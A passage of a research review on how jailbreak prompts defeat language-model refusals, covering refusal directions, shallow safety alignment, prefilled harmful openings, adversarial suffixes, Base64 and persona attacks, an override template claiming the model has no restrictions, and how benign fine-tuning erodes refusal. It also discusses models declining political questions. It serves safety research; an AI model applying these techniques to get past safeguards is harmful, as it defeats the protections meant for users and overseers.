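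The researchers also found signs that some of the relevant features are non-linear. A linear probe gives every activation a fixed weight and adds up the results, so unlike a small neural network, it can't detect a feature that matters only in combination with another. Both kinds of probe predicted jailbreak success about equally well, but their effects differed when the researchers used them to adjust the activations. Without adjustment, the models complied with 21.0% of harmful requests on average. The linear probe changed this to 15.2% or 27.8%, depending on the direction of the adjustment, and a simple neural probe changed it to 4.8% or 41.0%.

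A second, more elaborate neural probe gave 12.8% and 24.4%, close to the linear result. The ability to detect combinations therefore can't by itself explain why the simple neural probe worked so well.

### One direction or several

The findings of Kirch and colleagues are compatible with a single refusal direction, because many features of a prompt, including non-linear ones, could lower the projection onto that direction. A researcher can know that refusal depends on a direction without knowing which prompts will lower the projection.

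Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) challenge the single-direction account more directly in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of request. Some categories involved crime or hate speech, while others covered requests that were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as if it were a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

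Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The refusals differed mainly in style. One direction produced short expressions of confusion, another reminders that the model isn't human, and others warnings about illegality.

Weakening the safety direction had a more selective effect. Safety refusals mostly disappeared, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible or personal requests. A further analysis split the activations into thousands of simpler features. A small core of these features was active across many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to one or a few kinds. A single direction can therefore control how often a model refuses, even though the model represents different kinds of refusal differently.

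This is a reason to be cautious about the transfer results from Ball and colleagues. If subtracting a jailbreak vector makes a model more likely to refuse in general, it will stop other jailbreaks whether or not they work the same way. The subtraction was also rather crude. On Qwen 14B, where it stopped almost every jailbreak, it reduced accuracy on a standard knowledge test by 16 percentage points. The similarity between the vectors doesn't depend on the transfer results, so it is better evidence that the jailbreaks have something in common.

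### Why the first words of a reply matter

The refusal signal is strongest just before the reply because safety training has its main effect there. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue that this training mostly changes the probabilities of the reply's first few tokens, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases of refusal. Gemma 7B's chat version opened 96.7% of its replies with a single stock phrase. Researchers then supplied a refusal opening to the base versions, which had no safety training. Depending on the opening, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for base Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for base Gemma. Base models have evidently learned from ordinary text that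 someone who begins by declining doesn't usually go on to help. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by getting it to start with a refusal.

Qi and colleagues checked whether training had taken this shortcut. They compared the chat model's next-token probabilities with its base model's at each point in a set of harmful answers. The difference, measured by KL divergence, was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

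The probability of a harmful answer shows why this matters:

P(whole answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose, in another invented example, that training lowers the probability of a compliant opening to 0.1% but leaves a 90% chance that the model will continue once it has started. A direct request then gets a harmful answer 0.09% of the time. If a template raises the probability of the opening to 60%, the rate of harmful answers rises to 54%, even though the chance of continuing is still 90%.

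Real models behaved somewhat like this. Llama 2 7B Chat almost never answered the harmful requests when asked directly, but it gave harmful replies 42.1% of the time when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40. This supports Wei and colleagues' explanation of why templates that prescribe an opening or forbid the usual words of refusal work, and the explanation may also apply to role-play.

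Training methods can produce this shallowness unintentionally. People who write example answers don't normally start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, so once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings it could learn to recover from.

Qi and colleagues propose supplying the missing examples as a remedy. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model had to switch to the refusal after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained it on ordinary requests to preserve its usual behaviour.

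| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied settings for choosing words at random | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed. The improvement was greatest for supplied openings, which closely resemble the training examples, and smaller for the suffix. The model remained vulnerable to anyone who could fine-tune it on harmful answers. Qi and colleagues propose a second remedy for that case, which limits how far later fine-tuning can change the probabilities of the first five tokens. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this limit and 88.9% without it.

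### Recognition without refusal

Shallow alignment helps explain how a model can detect that a request is harmful and still comply. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, with their chat versions. Probes could already distinguish harmful from harmless requests in the base models. Later training didn't consistently make this easier, but it did strengthen the link between that distinction and refusal.

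To measure that link, the researchers calculated how much each part of a layer shifted the model towards words of refusal and away from words of compliance, then compared the shift for harmful and harmless requests. Each layer includes attention, which gathers information from other tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's activations separately. The MLPs' push towards refusing harmful requests increased with training in all 18 pairs. The last quarter of the layers supplied 23% of this push in the median base model and 64% in the median chat model.

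In six Qwen models that reason step by step before answering, the push stayed weak during the reasoning and jumped just before the first word of the answer, while the harmfulness signal remained detectable throughout. So for these models, the start of the visible answer still matters most, even after hundreds of words of reasoning.

Chua and colleagues also measured the harmfulness and refusal signals while the model was writing its reply. With persona prompts and PAIR, both signals were strong during a harmful answer, even when one had been weak before the reply. They think this recovery comes too late to change the answer. With CodeAttack, the signals recovered only partly. A model trained to stop partway through an answer, as in Qi and colleagues' remedy, might make better use of the late signals, though neither paper tests this directly.

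### How far the findings generalise

All of this work requires access to activations or to the probabilities of individual tokens, so outside researchers have done it on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The basic refusal direction has the widest support, with evidence from models of up to 72 billion parameters. Chua and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal separate at similar relative depths in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

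Several other conclusions rest only on small open-weight models. The similarity between jailbreak vectors comes from models of at most 14 billion parameters, the predictions of jailbreak success from models of at most 8 billion, and the 11 refusal directions from models of at most 9 billion. The main experiments on shallow alignment used two families of 7-billion-parameter models, and only Llama received the recovery training. None of these studies shows whether its findings hold inside the leading commercial models.

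Even among small models, the basis for refusal seems to vary. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested what information affects the decision to refuse by swapping parts of the activations between matched requests. In OLMo 3 7B, refusal depended mainly on a narrow signal of harm and very little on the broader information the model used for moral judgements. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals drew on that broader information, and the result for Qwen 2.5 7B was unclear. The full causal test covered only OLMo, with 42 pairs of requests, so the comparison doesn't establish that model families differ, but it is a reason not to generalise from one family.

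*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, step-by-step reasoning disrupts simple control of refusal through one direction. Reblitz-Richardson found that reasoning could lead OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B into or out of a refusal. For models like these, a measurement taken at the end of the prompt may not predict whether the model will refuse, because its later reasoning can still change the outcome.

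## Neutrality on political questions and even treatment of social groups

Refusal is one recognisable kind of reply, so researchers can count it or look for the activations behind it. Neutrality is harder to measure because it requires both abstention (not taking a side) and even treatment (doing as much for one side or group as for another), and these can conflict.

Suppose a user asks for a speech in favour of gun control and then for one against it. A model that declines both treats the sides evenly but isn't much help. A model that writes both equally well also treats the sides evenly, even though each speech takes a side. A model that writes only one treats them unevenly, and a jailbreak prompt that got it to write the other would make it more even-handed.

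OpenAI trained the early ChatGPT to avoid giving controversial opinions. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) suspect in *MILLSTONE* that Anthropic more recently did something similar by deliberately training Claude Opus 4 to decline questions about its political views.

### Questionnaires that force an answer

Many studies have given chat models the Political Compass Test, a multiple-choice questionnaire that places people on one scale from left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) describe how Motoki and colleagues compared ChatGPT's ordinary answers with those it gave while impersonating party supporters. The ordinary answers correlated at 0.957 with its answers as a Democrat and at −0.118 with its answers as a conservative.

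A questionnaire like this doesn't let the model set out both sides, as a neutral assistant normally would, so researchers add an instruction to pick an option. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues showed that this instruction can substantially influence the results. *How Far Will They Go?* (Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in that study, answers often changed with the method of forcing a choice and were highly sensitive to paraphrasing. A model's position on the chart may therefore reflect the wording of the test as much as any stable leaning.

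Forced-choice questionnaires also complicate jailbreak studies. Instructing a model not to give a neutral answer is itself a mild override, so its responses can't serve as a baseline for how it answers a direct request. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving models an open-ended task.

### Writing posts for every side

Ruiz and colleagues chose social media posts as the writing task because they wanted to know how useful a model would be to someone running a political influence campaign. They used the term "Overton window", which usually means the range of opinions acceptable in public debate, for the range of opinions a model can reliably express.

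They tested 31 open models, with between 0.27 and 397 billion parameters, on ten topics such as abortion, taxation and immigration. For each topic, they wrote nine statements running from the extreme left to the extreme right, with mainstream policies in the middle. Each model had to write a short, attention-grabbing post expressing each statement, and did so ten times. That makes 900 posts per model for each version of the prompt. A judge model then rated how fully each post expressed its statement, from 0 to 9. The score is the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

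score = (sum of all ratings ÷ 9) ÷ (*T* × *P* × *N*)

Here *T* is the 10 topics, *P* the 9 positions and *N* the 10 trials. Refusals and wildly off-topic posts get a rating of 0. If a model wrote perfect posts for six positions on every topic and refused the other three, it would score 0.667. A model that wrote posts rated 6 for all nine positions would get the same score.

Without a jailbreak prompt, the models scored 0.853 on average, and 23 of them scored above 0.85. Most of these models would write nearly any political opinion for anyone who asked, much as the 2023 models readily answered direct requests about political lobbying. Only Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, scored below 0.6.

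In 29 of the 31 models, scores were higher for positions on the left than on the right. The difference was clear on LGBTQ rights and immigration. Ruiz and colleagues also calculated the average position each model expressed, on a scale from 0 (far left) to 8 (far right), with 4 as the centre. The averages ranged from 3.27 to 4.03, and most were above 3.6, so the typical lean was slight.

The statements themselves may account for some of it. By a rough count, six of the ten statements at the extreme right call for killing or lethal force. At the extreme left, one calls for lethal force and another calls for erasing a country and its people. A model that refused to endorse violence against anyone would therefore appear to favour the left. Ruiz and colleagues didn't calibrate the distances between statements, because they mainly wanted to see how each model's score changed between prompts.

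### Which framings worked

Ruiz and colleagues tried seven additions to the request. The table's right-hand column leaves out Gemma 3 1B, whose score rose by about 0.7 with each of the three successful framings because it started at only 0.252.

| Addition to the request | Average change, 31 models | Average change, 30 models |
|---|---|---|
| Three example posts expressing the opinion | +0.083 | +0.063 |
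| Persona of a fanatical believer | +0.058 | +0.036 |
| Ban on hedging or mentioning other views | +0.045 | +0.022 |
| Claim of authority over the model | −0.034 | −0.057 |
| Plea that the user's career depends on the result | −0.076 | −0.084 |
| Claim that the posts are data for safety research | −0.077 | −0.091 |
| False claim that the model had already endorsed the opinion | −0.092 | −0.093 |

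The gains look small partly because the models already averaged 0.853, which left only 0.147 to gain. The example posts raised the score by more than half of that, but they are also the least like a jailbreak. Three good examples show a model what the user wants, so some of the gain may come from better posts rather than fewer refusals, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

The role-play framing worked better than the claim of authority, and the ban on hedging was the only override-style instruction that helped on average. Four of the seven framings backfired. The false claim of earlier agreement lowered the score of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model by 0.381, and the research pretext lowered Qwen3-Next 80B's by 0.450. These models may have been reacting to text that resembled an attack, as GPT-3.5 did in November 2023. None of the additions lowered Falcon-H1 34B's score.

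Combining framings didn't consistently work better than using the best single framing. Ruiz and colleagues built one combination by adding, at each step, the framing that helped Gemma 3 1B most. When they tried it on four other small models, it beat the best single framing on one of them. A combination built the same way on Qwen 3.5 27B beat the best single framing on two of four larger models and tied on a third.

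Three people rated 210 posts as a check on the judge, and any two of them were within one point of each other about 90% of the time. But Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was only 0.478, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Ruiz and colleagues attribute the low figure to the fact that most posts earned an 8 or a 9, which makes agreement by chance more likely and lowers alpha. The judge's scores matched the human consensus well on another measure (a weighted kappa of 0.795). Because so few posts earned low or middling scores, the check gives less assurance about how well the judge rates such posts.

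The larger limitation is that writing partisan text on request doesn't reveal a model's own view, just as speechwriters and debate teachers write opinions they don't hold. The score measures how willing and able a model is to write such text, not whether it would stay neutral if a user asked what it thought. The averages for each framing also combine left and right results, so they can't show whether a framing made a model more or less lopsided.

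### When a model declines to take a side

Triedman and Shmatikov tested whether models abstain from taking sides when asked to choose one. They used 107 disputes from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that collects arguments on both sides of public controversies. They worded each dispute in six neutral ways and ran each wording 15 times. Some prompts contained no arguments, while others contained arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or an equal number for each. They tested five models on all the disputes and four more on ten on which the first five disagreed strongly.

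When the prompt had no arguments, Claude Opus 4 declined to choose 83.3% of the time on gun control, 76.7% on American socialism, 74.4% on reparations for slavery, 68.9% on sanctuary cities and 37.8% on legal abortion. It declined more than 30% of the time on 19 issues. The other models declined 0.2% of the time on average.

Opus 4 almost never refused once the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. People had written these arguments for human readers, not as jailbreak prompts, and the text contained no character for the model to play and no claim that its rules had changed. Users do much the same thing when they paste two opposing articles into a chat and ask which is right.

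The arguments may have let the model treat a question about its own political preference as a request to judge which side has the stronger case. If so, the training covered stating personal opinions but not assessing other people's arguments, though both produce the same one-sided answer.

All six prompts told the model that it had to pick a side, and two explicitly ruled out neutral responses. Opus 4 therefore resisted a demand to choose when it had read no arguments and gave in when it had read some. The experiment doesn't show that it would volunteer an opinion after reading two balanced articles. A program classified the replies by looking for a choice of A or B in a few set formats, so it grouped malformed replies with refusals.

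Models that did choose could be swayed very easily by the arguments they were given. Asked whether historic statues should come down, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its answers evenly. Given only arguments in favour, it was in favour every time, and given only arguments against, it was against 97.2% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act in every trial when given only critical arguments. Adding one supportive argument cut that share to 6.7%.

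In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of the answers given without arguments were on the same side. Neutrality matters little on some of those issues, such as whether golf is a sport.

### Which positions move and which don't

Alali and colleagues asked a similar question about international disputes. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek, on 24 issues, most concerning Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. They asked about each issue directly in three wordings and took the majority answer as the model's stance. Then they tried four changes: adding an argument against that stance, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the question, and asking in a local language.

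In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the model's stance stayed the same throughout. No model changed its answer on whether Palestinians are oppressed or whether the 2017 blockade of Qatar was justified. Only Mistral 7B, the least stable model, changed its answer on equal rights for women or on which side is justified in the war in Ukraine. Eight of the nine models changed their answer at least once on the causes of the Arab Spring, and all nine did on whether religion should have a role in public life.

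GPT-5 reversed its conclusion about the causes of the Arab Spring after a brief counterargument, though both answers mentioned much the same grievances. Asked directly, it replied that democratic aspirations were the main cause and that unemployment and corruption had added to the anger. After the counterargument, it named corruption, unemployment and police brutality as the causes and described democracy as a means of addressing them.

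Language had the strongest effect. Alali and colleagues tested seven models on 18 issues, and changing the language changed the model's stance in 30 of 126 cases (24%). An opposing argument changed the same models' stance in 27 of 168 cases (16%). The comparison slightly favours language, because some disputes involved two languages and a changed stance in either one counted. Still, in 36.7% of the cases with two languages, the model took opposite stances in the two. GPT-4o mini supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's claim when asked in Turkish. Alali and colleagues suggest that a model draws more on texts in the language of the question, which often favour the local side.

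DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China when asked directly. According to the paper's detailed results, it held four of those positions under all four changes, but two of the changes altered its stance on human rights in Xinjiang.

Only one of the 216 majority stances under direct questioning was neutral, o3-mini's on Kashmir, and all four changes overturned it. That stance was already unstable, since at least one of the three direct wordings had produced a different answer.

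As in the other forced-choice tests, the questions encouraged the models to pick a side, and several ended with the names of two countries as options. The added arguments were only about a sentence long, and Alali and colleagues didn't test role-play. Role-play might change more positions, since *Persona Perspectives* found that political personas could reverse which words a model associated with good and bad.

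Whether a model's stance changes or stays stable doesn't by itself show whether the model is neutral. A model that supports equal rights for women under every wording is taking a side, but few people would want it to do otherwise. The count of stable stances treats all 24 issues alike, even though whether a model should abstain depends on whether the question is really contested.

### Refusing political prompts

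A model can also be uneven in what it refuses to discuss. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) studied this with 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that the platform had removed or withheld, some at governments' request. The other half came from a list of topics sensitive in China, which a language model also adapted to the United States, France, Russia, Italy and Israel.

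Seven models received the prompts both on their own and inside a jailbreak template. The template combines an override with emotional pressure, claiming that the model has no restrictions and that animals will suffer if it refuses. GPT-4o sorted the replies into complete refusals, partial refusals, full answers and failures (irrelevant or nonsensical replies).

| Model | Complete refusals, direct | Complete refusals, jailbreak | Full answers, direct | Full answers, jailbreak |
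|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 19.1% | 5.8% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 65.7% | 42.4% | 5.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.4% | 29.7% | 59.1% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 21.8% | 58.2% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B version) | 25.8% | 27.4% | 51.9% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 57.6% | 51.8% | 5.2% |

Refusals rose in four models and fell in three, but the falls are misleading. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals almost disappeared because 88.4% of its replies became failures. Full answers better show whether the template worked, and they increased only in Llama 3.3 70B, by less than four percentage points. GPT-4o's figures may be unreliable because its four categories add up to only 92% under the jailbreak and two of them are identical to Qwen's.

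A person who wanted answers to these prompts would usually have done better by asking directly. Yadav and colleagues tested only one template, and the models' developers may have trained against it, so the result doesn't rule out other templates working better.

Models answered most often when a prompt concerned the United States or France and refused most often when it concerned China or Russia, yet Yadav and colleagues conclude that refusal doesn't differ across countries. Their reason seems to be that models that refused often for one country also refused often for the others. That is a difference between models, and each model could still refuse more often about China than about France. The rewritten prompts may also have differed in severity by country.

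To separate political censorship from ordinary caution, Yadav and colleagues replaced each prompt with a mild question asking whether the model could answer questions about the same topics. Refusal rates dropped to between 0.9% and 26.7% across models. They regard any refusal of these mild questions as censorship and single out Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek R1. The evidence against Llama is weak because its 26.7% rate excludes failures, which made up 87% of its replies. It refused only 3.5% of all the mild questions. DeepSeek refused 11.8% and had no failures.

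### Stereotypes with and without a jailbreak prompt

Tests of how models treat social groups often rely on stereotypes. Cantini, Cosenza and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Really Bias-Free?*, used jailbreak prompts to test whether models that avoid stereotypes when asked directly can still produce them. They found that these prompts could draw biased replies from leading models despite safety training.

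A larger follow-up, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness to Bias Elicitation in Large Language Models* (Cantini, Orsino and colleagues, 2025), added more kinds of question, bias and attack. It introduced a benchmark called CLEAR-Bias, which covers age, disability, ethnicity, gender, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status, as well as three combinations of these, such as gender with ethnicity. Each of the ten categories has 20 basic questions, for a total of 200. The researchers then applied seven jailbreak techniques, with three variants each, to every question, producing another 4,200 prompts.

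In one question, a rich White customer and a poor Black customer are looking at watches in an expensive shop, and an employee monitors one of them more closely. The model has to choose which one, although the story doesn't contain the answer.

Cantini and colleagues distinguish four kinds of reply:

- The model declines to answer.
- It debiases the question, for example by pointing out that the story gives no grounds for choosing.
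- It chooses the stereotype, here the poor Black customer.
- It chooses the counter-stereotype, here the rich White one.

The first two replies count towards robustness. Separating the last two matters for fairness, because a model that always chose the counter-stereotype would still treat the groups unequally. The benchmark also measures misunderstandings of the task separately, so that a garbled response to an encoded question doesn't count as prejudice.

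Cantini and colleagues first ask a model the basic questions, then apply jailbreak prompts only in the categories where it proved safe. This avoids attributing existing bias to a jailbreak. It also means the jailbreak results cover only the categories where each model initially proved safe, which may differ between models.

Age, disability and the combined categories were among those with the most bias. No model was fully robust. Two techniques worked across model families. One translates the question into a language with little training data, which fits mismatched generalisation. The other forbids the apologetic or cautious wording typical of refusals, which fits competing objectives. Wei and colleagues identified these two weaknesses using dangerous requests. The benchmark also includes role-play, but Cantini and colleagues don't single it out as effective in the same way.

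Some small models were safer than larger ones, and newer generations were only slightly safer than older ones. Models fine-tuned for medicine tended to be less safe than general-purpose models. Medical training can evidently weaken protection against stereotypes, even though its purpose is unrelated.

Earlier models showed a partly similar pattern. In *Understanding Large Language Model Vulnerabilities to Social Bias Attacks*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues attacked models including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told the models to begin their answers with set words, told them not to refuse, and used attack prompts learned by a computer. Attacks involving gender generally worked better than those involving race or religion. Larger models were often more vulnerable than smaller ones, and base models more vulnerable than their fine-tuned versions, so fine-tuning provided some protection.

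Both kinds of question in CLEAR-Bias give the model a fixed set of options, a weakness the benchmark shares with political questionnaires. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* criticises existing bias tests for relying on simple templates or multiple-choice questions that miss the complexity of real use. A model that sensibly declines to guess about the shop might still write a worse job reference for one applicant than for another.

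### When the group named changes the outcome

Refusal can be uneven if a jailbreak succeeds more often when the request mentions one group than another. *BiasJailbreak* (2024) tested this by changing the demographic words in jailbreak prompts. The Decoder's *LLMs are easier to jailbreak using keywords from marginalized groups, study finds* reports that prompts naming marginalised groups were more likely to produce unwanted output than prompts naming privileged ones. On GPT-4o, the success rate differed by 20% depending on the group.

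*BiasJailbreak* attributes the difference in success rates to safety training. On this account, developers who try to prevent harm to some groups teach the model to treat words for those groups differently, and an attacker can exploit that. This is plausible, but the difference alone can't establish it, because the model could have learned different associations for those words during pretraining. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version would help distinguish the two explanations.

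The proposed remedy is a defensive prompt, which needs no extra model and no second pass over the reply. Such a prompt could lower the success rate for every group and still leave the difference between groups, so tests should report both.

Models can also be led to give biased answers to medical questions. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) tried four strategies for doing this. Priming the model with a cognitive bias worked 81.1% of the time, while emotional, identity-based and linguistic manipulation each worked about 24% of the time. Every model gave a biased answer under at least one of the four strategies in more than 80% of scenarios.

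Each model had four chances to fail in that last figure, so it isn't comparable with the success rate of a single prompt. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 resisted best, while QwQ 32B and Gemma 3 were the most vulnerable. The result suggests that a prompt that steers a model's judgement can do more damage than one that mentions a person's identity. Such steering doesn't necessarily trigger a refusal, because the model still appears to be giving ordinary medical advice.

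### Whether neutrality gives way more easily than refusal

Abstention can be measured in the same form as protection:

neutrality gap = share of replies taking no side when asked directly − share taking no side with the added text

Some published arguments were enough to take Claude Opus 4 from declining 83.3% of the time on gun control to almost never declining, a gap of about 83 points. That is larger than the 76.5-point protection gap for fraud in the GPT-4 example from 2023. But gun control was the issue on which Opus 4 declined most often, and the same calculation for legal abortion gives at most 38 points. The other models in that test almost never declined to begin with, so their gaps would be close to zero however biased their answers were.

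Jailbreak-style prompts did poorly on political material. Four of the seven framings that Ruiz and colleagues tried lowered compliance, and Yadav and colleagues' template reduced full answers in six of seven models. Many of the models already wrote partisan text when asked directly, so these results don't show that political neutrality is robust.

None of these studies tested the same models on both dangerous requests and contested questions with the same templates and judge. The persona experiments by Shah and colleagues come closest, but they used different personas for each topic.

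The available measures therefore can't show that neutrality in general is weaker than refusal. They do support the narrower claim that ordinary context can lead a model to stop abstaining, even without a jailbreak. Even treatment needs its own measure, because a prompt that removes a one-sided refusal can make a model fairer while weakening its safeguards. A direct comparison would use the same templates for both kinds of request and separately score whether the model answers, whether it takes a side, and whether it would do the same for the other side.

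## Which kinds of safety fine-tuning hold up

A jailbreak prompt may work on one model and fail on another because their developers used different methods of safety fine-tuning. The models usually also differ in pretraining and training data, so only a controlled comparison can show how much the method contributed.

### SFT, DPO and RLHF under the same prompts

*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, on 520 harmful requests. Three had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and two had direct preference optimisation (DPO). The other two, both Meta's Llama chat models, had SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

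The researchers built each prompt from optional parts: a safety reminder in the system prompt, a template instruction about how to begin the answer, and an attack, such as encoding the request in Base64 or adding a nonsensical suffix. A judge model scored each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B, offers the closest comparison, because its DPO version is its SFT version with further training. With the safety reminder on, the success rates were:

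| Prompt | Zephyr, SFT | Zephyr, SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Template instruction, no attack | 80.4% | 20% |
| Base64 with template instruction | 96.2% | 11.7% |
| Base64 without it | 0% | under 1% |
| Suffix with template instruction | 95% | 19% |
| Suffix without it | 54% | 33% |

Under Base64, the DPO version led by 84 points with the template instruction, but the lead disappeared without it. The instruction also made the SFT version more vulnerable to the suffix and the DPO version less vulnerable.

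The zero is odd. If a model this small can't read Base64, it shouldn't have been able to answer the encoded requests 96% of the time with the instruction on. The judge may have given high scores to replies that began as instructed and then said something that only sounded harmful.

The safety reminder wasn't reliable either. Under Base64 with the template instruction, it lowered the attack's success rate on Llama 2 from 31.2% to 22.1% but slightly raised it on the SFT version of Zephyr, from 92.9% to 96.2%.

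Machado and colleagues conclude that a single attack success rate can mislead. It is an equally poor basis for ranking training methods. The two RLHF models varied least, but Meta trained them from its own base models and data, so RLHF may not be the reason. Even Zephyr's DPO version was trained on extra data.

### When an attack combines techniques

A model could learn to resist each known technique and still fail when several are combined. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model whose training covered the instruction hierarchy and reasoning about safety. They wrote ten prompts for each of seven categories of harm. One familiar technique used alone had a success rate of 14.3%, compared with 71.4% for a combination of techniques.

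These percentages are coarse because they represent one category out of seven and five out of seven. The paper also reports results for only one of the techniques on its own, so it doesn't show how well the model resisted the others.

Shida and colleagues, who work for a security company, think the combination overloads the model's reasoning until it stops applying its rules, but they took no measurements inside the model that could confirm this. Mismatched generalisation is a simpler explanation, since the safety training probably contained few such combinations. The strongest attacks that Wei and colleagues built in 2023 also combined methods, so newer training doesn't seem to have removed the weakness, at least in this model.

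### Training on collected jailbreak prompts

An obvious remedy is to train the model on jailbreak prompts. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) gathered tactics from real users' jailbreaks, partly by hand and partly with GPT-4, and used them to build a training set called WildJailbreak. Some of its examples teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Others pair harmless requests worded like jailbreaks with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse anything worded that way.

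Safety fine-tuning seems to need jailbreak prompts as well as plain harmful requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) trained models to reason about safety using only plain harmful requests. The models became much more resistant to several simple attacks, but the improvement held up less well on WildJailbreak's prompts. A larger set of training examples gave a similar result.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) targets the protection gap directly, using the model's refusal of a direct request as the training target for its reply to the same request inside a jailbreak prompt. Training used 100 harmful requests and testing used another 100, but the jailbreaks in both had the same format, so the test doesn't measure how well the method works on unfamiliar formats.

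Developers might also make a model look robust by training it on the benchmark. To test this, *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, fine-tuned two older models on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The older models improved but remained far behind newer ones. The survey attributes the newer models' robustness to better data, several stages of training and more testing by people trying to break them. This explanation is plausible, but the survey reaches it by elimination, and the newer models differ in other ways too.

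Models given the same safety training can still have different weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, using data that included WildJailbreak. They then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

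Two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data and 0.779 for models from runs on different data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the most effective on another from the same run 67% of the time, but on a model from a separate run on the same data only 27% of the time. The pattern held when the researchers used other public safety data for one set of models.

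If a developer trains one base model by one method and a different base model by another, differences in the results may come partly from chance variation in pretraining. Starting both methods from the same base model avoids this. Chang and colleagues studied only very small models, and larger ones might vary less.

### How later training on harmless data weakens refusal

Later training can also weaken safety fine-tuning. Companies often train a finished chat model further for their own work, and even harmless examples can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

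Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. Before this training, the model complied with 0.7% of harmful requests made directly. After training on 1,600 harmless examples of either general instructions or programming tasks, it complied with 34.0% to 59.0%, depending on the dataset and random seed. The same amount of training on school mathematics or medical exam questions made almost no difference.

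In the worst of these cases, protection under the direct request fell from 99.3% to 41.0%, so there was much less protection left for a jailbreak prompt to remove.

Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models, and compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points in 84 of them. In all 138, the activations at the end of the request still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Just before the reply, however, the activations for harmful requests had moved closer to those for harmless ones, and this shift was larger in models whose refusal had weakened more. Jailbreak prompts that use a persona produce a similar pattern without any change to the model.

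Studies differ on which training data weakens safety most. *Multitask Mayhem* (Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) found the largest losses after training on code and translation. After training on 1,000 harmless code samples, Llama 3.1 8B answered 90.2% of harmful coding requests, up from 39.2%. In the newer study, training on general instructions weakened refusal more consistently than training on code.

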